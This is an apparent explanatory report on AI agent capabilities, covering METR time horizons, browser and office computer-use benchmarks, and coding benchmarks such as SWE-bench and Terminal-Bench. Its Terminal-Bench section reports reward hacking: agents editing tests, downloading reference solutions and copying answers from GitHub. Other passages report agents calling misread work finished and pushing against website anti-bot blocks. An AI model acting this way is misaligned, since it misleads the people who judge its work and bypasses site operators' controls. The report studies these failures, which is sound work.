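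| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 h | 1.1 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 39 min | o3, about 1 h 30 min | Older |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) | Claude Opus 4, 1 h 41 min | 1.1 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 2 h 53 min (1 h 21 min–6 h 51 min) | Claude Opus 4.5, 4 h 49 min | Older |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | about a working week | – | November 2026 |

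On the older suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about a quarter higher than GPT-5, which scored 2 hours 18 minutes. The newer model looks like a step back only because the suite changed.

Google lagged in 2025. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that METR tested reached a task length of 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 and about 80 for Claude Opus 4. The gap to o3 is 1.2 doublings, or between six and seven months of progress at the rate METR was then measuring for models since 2023, and o3 was already two months old. *tdko's Shortform*, which relayed the result, called it worse than expected "given how good the model is otherwise", but noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had never scored especially well on SWE-bench either. The weakness therefore seems to have been in long programming tasks rather than in the model's abilities generally.

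The evidence that Google lagged OpenAI in time horizons is strong for mid-2025 but thin for any later date. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its chart in February 2026, eleven weeks after Google released it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. It warns that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. By November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon was within a point of OpenAI's best model on ARC-AGI-3, though that benchmark's puzzle games are very different from a week of programming.

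Over this period Anthropic was the closer rival to OpenAI. At the end of 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was well above its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours and contained almost all of the interval for OpenAI's model, so METR's data could not establish which was better.

### What a horizon does not mean

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. The most common misreading is that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work for two hours on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and need to look up less.

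The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault and you have to remember the earlier steps to understand the next one. Length alone doesn't make a task hard in METR's sense. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could have split the work between them.

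At its 50% horizon, an agent can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's original horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

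This makes retrying less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. With the GPT-5 pattern, and a 50% chance on the tasks where results vary, three attempts would produce a success on only about 62% of tasks. But a user who learns which tasks fall in the first group can rely on the agent for those more than a 50% horizon implies.

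METR also stresses that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people who set the times were new to each task, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR rates them on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as vague goals or dependence on other people, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

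So a company cannot look up its own tasks on METR's chart. But if agents are improving at a similar rate on its work, it can use the chart to estimate roughly how long it might wait for them to succeed at tasks they fail today. An agent whose horizon is an eighth of what the company needs is three doublings short, which would take about eleven months at the latest rate.

### How solid the numbers are

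The chart is weakest at its upper end. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

METR needs long tasks because it can estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if the agent fails some tasks. Once an agent completes nearly everything in the suite, the estimate depends on a few of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval becomes very wide. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In May 2026, when METR added an early version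 of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to deal with this, but an estimate of about a working week has had much less scrutiny than one of two hours.

Small decisions in the analysis also affect the results more as the suite runs out of hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing, the doubling time between them would rise from 3.7 months to 4.3, still well below the seven months of the old trend.

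Errors in the human timings could be larger. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even where it rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR also averages only the times of people who succeed, so someone who gives up after six hours isn't counted. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points to a bias in the other direction, since its contractors know less about each task than a professional who does such work every day. If all the timings were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

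But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. A factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at the current rate. The chart is therefore much more reliable for judging how fast agents are improving than for judging whether today's best agent can do a 20-hour task or a 40-hour one.

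ErnestScribbler identifies one error that could distort the growth trend and that the public data cannot rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would have finished sooner than average engineers. METR would then have underestimated how long the longest tasks take an average engineer. As a result, its time horizons for the best models would be too low, and the true growth would be even faster than it reports.

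Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line this implies with a flexible curve, estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of all 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, the straight line works fairly well. Their version also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard version did, on all twelve measures they used.

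Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The fastest rate in the table of doubling times, 89 days since 2024, includes some growth in the range where longer tasks are barely harder for agents. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model for much of 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and the following year's models were past an hour. But the recent pace doesn't depend on growth in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond it, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and from there to Opus 4.5 the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months.

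Their results still partly support METR. Their model also gives each AI a general ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, those scores follow METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the January data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply. Moss also thinks METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten, a much more serious criticism than any made of the 50% figures.

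Other critics think the chart understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% pass mark becomes a tougher standard relative to human performance as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with human success rates at each task length, and suggests that agents will match people in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has played down those human success rates because its contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks. That is a good reason for caution, since contractors who give up out of boredom lower the human success rate and make agents look better by comparison.

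### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Cotra reasoned that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which would lead to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

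Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take that number literally, because its confidence interval was wide, and relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

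METR's November result of about a working week is well above the median she forecast in January and at the top of her original range. The choice of trend explains most of her error. Thirteen months of growth from five hours gives about 20 hours if task length doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, and a little over 40 if it doubles every 131 days. METR published the 131-day figure two weeks after she made the forecast.

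Her March guess of more than 100 hours is still higher than the measurements. If a model released in early September had a horizon of 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours. Errors in the human timings alone could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so METR could hardly tell 85 hours from 100.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning at such lengths. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can plan a month-long software project and divide up the work. She suspects that many projects of several months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might carry on almost indefinitely, with some dividing up the project and others doing the pieces. She thinks this probably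 won't fully work, because people on a long project rely on an understanding of the whole project that written plans don't capture, and dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

Nguyen and Fithian had warned that difficulty might level off again, or climb steeply, on tasks longer than those then in the suite. Cotra's argument gives a reason to expect it to level off. If it does, horizons could grow from a week to several months with only a modest gain in ability. The chart would then exaggerate how much the models had improved, but an agent that could finish a project of several months would be just as useful.

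## Can agents operate a browser and office software?

METR's tasks are mostly programming, which an agent can do by writing text. But much office work takes place in programs designed for a person with a screen and a mouse. The best agents now operate those programs almost without error. In December 2026, three of them scored 98% on a set of tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Published results for shopping, booking and form-filling on real websites are much lower, but nearly all come from older models.

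### From a screenshot to a click

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives a simple example of computer use in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). A spreadsheet of office supplies has no total for June, and the agent has to fill it in:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a screenshot of the spreadsheet.
2. The model finds the empty cell in the picture and returns a click at the coordinates (210, 237).
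3. The scaffold carries out the click.
4. The model adds up the three June figures it has read off the screen, and returns the keystrokes "200" and Enter.
5. Once the file has saved, the model calls a tool named "finish".

The model has to read the figures correctly and find the exact position of the empty cell on the screen. Models have improved quickly at finding positions. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out less than two months earlier.

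A screenshot is a still picture, so an agent can click in the wrong place if a pop-up moves after the screenshot is taken. Each cycle of screenshot and action also takes time, so developers let some models send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. This cut the number of turns Claude Opus 4.8 needed on one long benchmark from about 190 to about 103 per task.

### How the tests mark an agent

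WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on imitation websites that the researchers host. OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks on a virtual computer with ordinary desktop programs. In both, a script checks the result, for example by inspecting the file the agent was supposed to change. Every agent gets the same pages, and no website blocks it.

WebVoyager tests agents on 15 live websites, and Online-Mind2Web uses 136. Researchers don't control these sites, and the pages change from week to week. A fixed answer key would go out of date, so a language model usually judges the agent's work from screenshots. Most tasks only involve finding something, because researchers can't place hundreds of real orders or submit hundreds of job applications.

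Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) get around this problem in *ClawBench*, a benchmark of 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, bookings and applications. A person first completes each task, and the researchers note the message the browser would send to the site at the last step. When an agent reaches that step, their software records and blocks the message. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's.

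Scoring rules also differ in how they treat unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a much harder successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, while the strict score counts only tasks with every checkpoint passed. When the benchmark came out in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%.

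### The scores since launch

The table shows how much agents have improved. Many of the recent figures come from Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, which collects published results. Steel.dev sells browser services to people who build agents, and the agents' developers reported many of the scores themselves. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Test | Early score | OpenAI, later | Google, later | Highest by late 2026 | People |
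|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | about 14% (2023) | 58.1% (CUA) | – | 74.3% | about 78% |
| OSWorld | about 12% (2024) | 38.1% (CUA); 75.0% (GPT-5.4) | – | 90.2% | 72.4% |
| WebVoyager | 83.5% (Project Mariner, 2024) | 87.0% (CUA) | 88.9% (Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) | 99.2% | – |
| Online-Mind2Web | 61% (Operator, 2025) | 93.0% (GPT-5.4) | – | 97.0% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 69.2% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 77.9% | – |

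WebArena is the only test in the table on which agents still trail a known human score. The best result is now 74.3%, from WebTactix, a scaffold running DeepSeek v3.2, a model about a year old. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) gives an out-of-date best of 61.7%. No GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model is among the top three, so the remaining gap may only mean that the leading companies have stopped running the test.

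Agents passed the human score on OSWorld during 2026. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, according to LLM Stats. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists the top agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% as of August. The human score comes from the original version, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but the change of version is unlikely to explain a lead of nearly 18 points.

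Agents are further from solving OSWorld 2.0 than its row suggests. The 72.6% that OpenAI advertised for Astra is a partial-credit score on the subset of tasks that need no internet access. For three agents with partial-credit scores between 67% and 73%, Steel.dev also lists the share of tasks they fully completed, which was only 28% to 32%. If Astra is similar, it fails to fully complete about two tasks in three. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at the top of the table, fully completed 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Google's score is the best of three runs on the offline subset, so the gap of three and a half points between Astra and Gemini 4 Argon isn't good evidence that OpenAI's agent is better.

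Even so, the best strict score, excluding Anthropic's modified run, rose from 20.6% in June to 32.0% by mid-November. The agents may not have improved quite that much, because the second score comes from a later release of the benchmark, which changed tasks and grading.

### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis tried to build a new benchmark of office work but found that the best agents had already saturated it, so it published those findings instead, on 8 December 2026.

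The test has 52 main tasks. In each, the agent got a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder, and had to edit the files in the web versions of Excel, Word or PowerPoint. It saw only screenshots. Many browser agents can also read a page's underlying text, but Office draws much of its interface, including the spreadsheet grid, as an image, and Artificial Analysis gave the agents no other access to the files. They had 15 tools for looking, clicking, typing and moving around, one for sending several actions at once, and one for finishing. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and all had a two-hour limit. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

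OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Two tasks that involved following a drawn line accounted for most of the points these models lost. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and Astra 99.9%.

Partial credit, which can inflate an agent's score, makes little difference here. Opus lost points only on those two tasks, so even without partial credit it would have completed at least 50 of the 52, or 96%.

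The agents had little trouble with the mouse and keyboard. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis audited the points lost by seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of them, depending on the model. A misread figure can be worse than a missed click, because the file looks finished and the agent usually reports that it is.

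Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same briefs and files without a browser. They could run code, view images and finish, and nothing else. The top models scored two or three points higher than before, at a half to a third of the cost:

| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

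The savings were larger on another 25 banking tasks, which were much longer and had a median of ten source files each. Using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A program can change a thousand cells in one step and read their exact values, so the agent avoids the cost of screenshots and the risk of misreading them.

Some agents already use code instead of the screen when they can. On OSWorld 2.0, which is meant to test the use of graphical programs, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to software, though it did less well when a rule or a change was visible only on the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the screen. The 98% score is therefore less relevant to a company that can give an agent its files directly. Computer use matters most for old or closed software and for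 other people's websites.

### On other people's websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues tested the agents of early 2025 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark they built because they thought existing scores were too high. Browser Use, a free browser agent, completed about 30% of the tasks, though its developers had claimed a success rate of 89% on other web tasks. Operator did best, completing 61%.

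That warning was fair for the agents of the time, but it mostly doesn't apply to today's. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 has since scored 93.0% and a commercial version of Browser Use has scored 97.0%. More lenient grading might explain a few points of the roughly sixty-point gain, but surely not all of it.

ClawBench is more recent and gives a much bleaker picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 in a single scaffold, OpenClaw:

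| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any model, although a person had completed each of them while the researchers were preparing the test. The researchers had left out the most awkward cases, such as sites that require a code sent to a phone.

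This table makes little sense as a ranking of ability. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on one set of live websites and 6.5% on another, ClawBench, and Google's small Gemini 3 Flash did twice as well as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4 made an average of only 13 tool calls per task and quit in 85 of its 153 runs. It scored 93.0% using OpenAI's own computer-use tools. So its ClawBench score probably reflects a poor fit with OpenClaw, or an unwillingness to act for the user, more than an inability to use a website. Human reviewers passed only 8.5% of its runs, so harsh marking doesn't explain the low score.

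The other widely reported study appeared at the end of August 2026 and is weaker evidence than its headlines imply. Decodo, which sells proxy and web-scraping services, ranked 45 agent products on ten functions, with up to two points for each. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Decodo first scored how clearly each vendor documented a function, then tested selected claims in real use, noting crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks. Claude for Chrome and Amazon's Nova Act scored highest, with 18 points out of 20 each. ChatGPT's desktop app scored 17 and its Chrome extension 14.

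Purchases and other transactions had the lowest average, 0.43 out of two, though six products, including ChatGPT's desktop app, got full marks. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* nonetheless concluded from the average that agents can often reach the checkout but can't complete a purchase. Because the points depend partly on documentation, the average doesn't mean that agents complete a fifth of purchases. The study is more useful as a guide to what products offer. For example, the documentation for about half of the 35 products advertised as doing multi-step work mentioned no point at which the agent asks the user before doing something irreversible.

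### Why the results differ

Some of the gap exists because ClawBench tested models several generations behind Astra and Opus 5.5. In mid-November, Steel.dev still listed Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% as the best score. Agents' performance on real sites also changes quickly. In *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, Zecchini (2026) followed agents from November 2025 and warns that they may now complete tasks they failed in December, while new models may fail in new ways. We can't tell how much of the gap remains without a ClawBench result for a current model.

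Some obstacles don't depend much on the model. Many websites try to block automated visitors, and the way ClawBench's agents typed and moved the mouse revealed that they were automated. When a site blocked them, they often kept trying. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. *BrowserArena*, an earlier test on live sites, also found that agents had trouble with CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners. A more capable agent may get past more of these barriers, but whether it should is a separate question. According to the AI Agent Index, no established standards exist for how agents should behave on websites, and developers have designed some agents to get around the blocks. In the office test, the agents worked on files in a prepared folder, using software that didn't block them.

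Caution also lowers scores on ClawBench. For six of the eight models, many failed runs ended at the last step, with the form filled in but the order not placed. OpenAI trained Operator to stop and ask before placing an order, and most users would probably want it to. But nobody is there to answer during the test, so an agent that stops to ask fails, even if it would have bought the right thing after getting a yes.

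Strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 are low for a different reason, which is that the work itself is difficult. The websites are imitations, nothing blocks the agent, and a simulated user can answer questions. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must find the right amount among untidy receipts, match it to bank records, look up an employee number in an old report, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes what it should do. Agents carried out the individual steps well, but they failed because they forgot a condition, missed the email, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. In the June tests, none of the models whose results were plotted by task length completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

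Strict marking then magnifies small lapses. An agent with a 98% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would pass all of them only 58% of the time. The office tasks were shorter, and their briefs more or less told the agent what to do. Artificial Analysis looked for ways to make them harder, but found none that were fair and still separated the top models on browser use.

Two other tests suggest that the kind of task matters even with recent models. HealthAdminBench covers hospital paperwork, such as insurance appeals, in simulated software. The best score Steel.dev lists is 51.9%, shared by Claude Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8. ShellBench, released two weeks before the office results, gives agents everyday chores in a workspace full of old records, receipts and long email threads. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6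 Astra came first with 62.5%. The same model scored 98% in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. ShellBench isn't specifically a browser test, so difficulty with clicking doesn't explain its low scores. They suggest that agents struggle, as they did with the expense claim, to work out what needs doing from records that are incomplete, out of date or in conflict.

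## Can agents do software engineering and other professional work?

The best coding agents now fix almost all clearly described bugs and complete somewhat more than half the tasks on programming tests designed to be hard for them. Results for other professional work vary far more from test to test. In March 2026, professionals judged the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as an expert's in 83% of comparisons on one benchmark. Eight months later, newer models scored at most 12% on a different benchmark.

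### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published *SWE-bench* in October 2023. They collected about 90,000 changes that programmers had made to twelve Python projects, and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and came with tests. One of these comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. A user had reported that a function gave wrong answers when one model was nested inside another. The researchers turned the report into a task in three steps:

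1. They restored Astropy to its state just before the fix.
2. They ran the developers' tests on the old code and on the repaired code. Two tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code, so these became the target. Tests that passed on both would catch any new damage.
3. They gave the agent the old code and the user's report, and marked its edited code with both groups of tests, much as SWE-Bench Pro does now. The agent got credit only if every test passed.

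The developers had fixed the bug by changing a single line that had filled part of a table with ones instead of the correct values. An agent can fix it some other way, as long as the tests pass. Using tests makes marking quick and cheap, but the developers wrote them to check their own fix, so they may not catch every wrong one.

Claude 2, the best model when SWE-bench came out, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that programmers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them. By May 2025 codex-1 had reached 72.1%, and in November Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9%.

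Scores on SWE-bench Verified then stopped separating models. In February 2026 the benchmark's own leaderboard, which runs models in one simple scaffold, had Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 75.6%, according to the blog gu-log. The newer model solved six fewer tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified the same month and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which remained useful only a little longer. GPT-6 Astra has since solved 96.9% of the tasks that Dan and colleagues kept after repairing SWE-Bench Pro.

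### What a passing patch is worth

Some patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified are wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested passing patches more thoroughly and estimated that weak tests had inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

The problem was worse in the original benchmark, because some bug reports or the comments below them contained the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) found that an early agent running GPT-4 fell from 12.5% to 4.0% when leaked answers and weakly tested patches were excluded. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, concludes that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes came from weak tests or leaked training data. But even an error of 8.5 points, as in *SWE-Bench+*, can't account for a rise of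 more than 70 points.

Memorised answers are harder to dismiss, because the projects and their fixes are public and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on material about these tasks. Memorisation may therefore inflate scores more over time and make progress look faster than it is, though nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is.

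Faulty tests can also lower scores. In early 2026 OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and judged that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct code. Those tasks, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, account for 16 percentage points of the score. Faulty tests therefore explain part of the slowdown in scores near 80%, and the models were probably still improving.

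A patch can also be correct but not good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all. METR used that figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, and still found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing patches.

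This is the largest of the errors, and it affects the level of the scores more than the trend. The success rate by the maintainers' standard was about 24 points below the automatic score and rose about 10 points a year more slowly, though the estimate of the difference in growth is quite uncertain. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about 38 points a year between August 2024 and November 2025, so subtracting 10 leaves most of the improvement. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches may have been approved after one more revision.

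### The harder coding tests

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work than SWE-bench. Its current tasks include repairing a payments pipeline, transcribing choral music from a recording and modelling an impeller in design software. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first version, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. More than 100 people helped write and review the tasks for version 3.0, whose sponsors included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

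| Version | Date | Tasks | Best score around release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2% (Claude Opus 4) |
| 2.1 | 2026 | 89 | 83.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| 3.0 | mid-2026 | 74 | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 4.0 | by September 2026 | 66 | 57.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Terminal-Bench (2025) noted that Opus 4's 43.2% was the lowest score Anthropic reported for the model on any benchmark. A year later, the best agents scored almost twice as high. Scores dropped after version 2.1 only because the tasks got harder. The same model, Fable 5, scored 83.8% on that version and 33.8% on the next. The harder tasks also separated the models better. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7, and xAI's Grok 4.5 went from slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 to slightly behind it.

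Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task. Two of the eight were removed because all the latest models solved them five times out of five, and another two because their solutions had appeared in public. These changes made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 34.4% on version 3.0 and 37.3% on version 4.0. Astra's 57.7%, which Vellum reproduces from OpenAI's own table, is therefore a real gain of about 20 points in under two months. Artificial Analysis got almost the same result in its own runs, with 56% for Astra and 37% for Sol.

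Those runs also guarded against reward hacking. When an attempt passed, a second agent reviewed everything the first one had done. The attempt scored zero if the first agent had edited the tests, downloaded the reference solution or given an answer it had never computed. Searching online for a solution without finding one was allowed. The second agent surely missed some cases, but the risk without such checks is large. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model that had been copying solutions failed 114 tasks it had previously passed, or at least 15 points. More capable agents may also be better at finding shortcuts, so reward hacking could exaggerate how fast agents are improving as well as how good they are.

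Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows how quickly coding tests now become outdated. The index averages three benchmarks, one of which was a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro when the index began in May 2026. Artificial Analysis replaced that subset in June with DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, and replaced DeepSWE in October.

The current replacement is FrontierCode 2.0, from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. Its 132 tasks are changes to real projects, and Cognition doesn't publish them, so agents are much less likely to have memorised the answers. The test measures whether a maintainer would accept the agent's change. A change that fails any essential check scores zero, and any other scores between 70% and 100%, depending on less important faults. This deals with METR's objection fairly directly, except that a language model applies the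 maintainer's standards.

The index also includes Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA. SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 questions about how a piece of code behaves. An answer counts only if it covers every item on the question's checklist, and the checklists average more than ten items.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on the index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and seven points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench and 8 on SWE-Atlas-QnA, but scored 68% on DeepSWE to Sol's 72%. OpenAI's own table has Astra slightly ahead on DeepSWE, at 74.1% to 72.7%. Four points on that test is four or five tasks, so the safest reading is that Astra was no better at it than Sol.

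OpenAI's next release didn't improve on this. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better coding, but according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same on the coding index as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because its answers about code more often left out key facts. However, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra.

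Google has roughly caught up. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity scaffold, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 58 in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Gemini's average cost at $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2. Gemini's 59 can't be compared with Astra's 62 from September because the index's tests changed in between.

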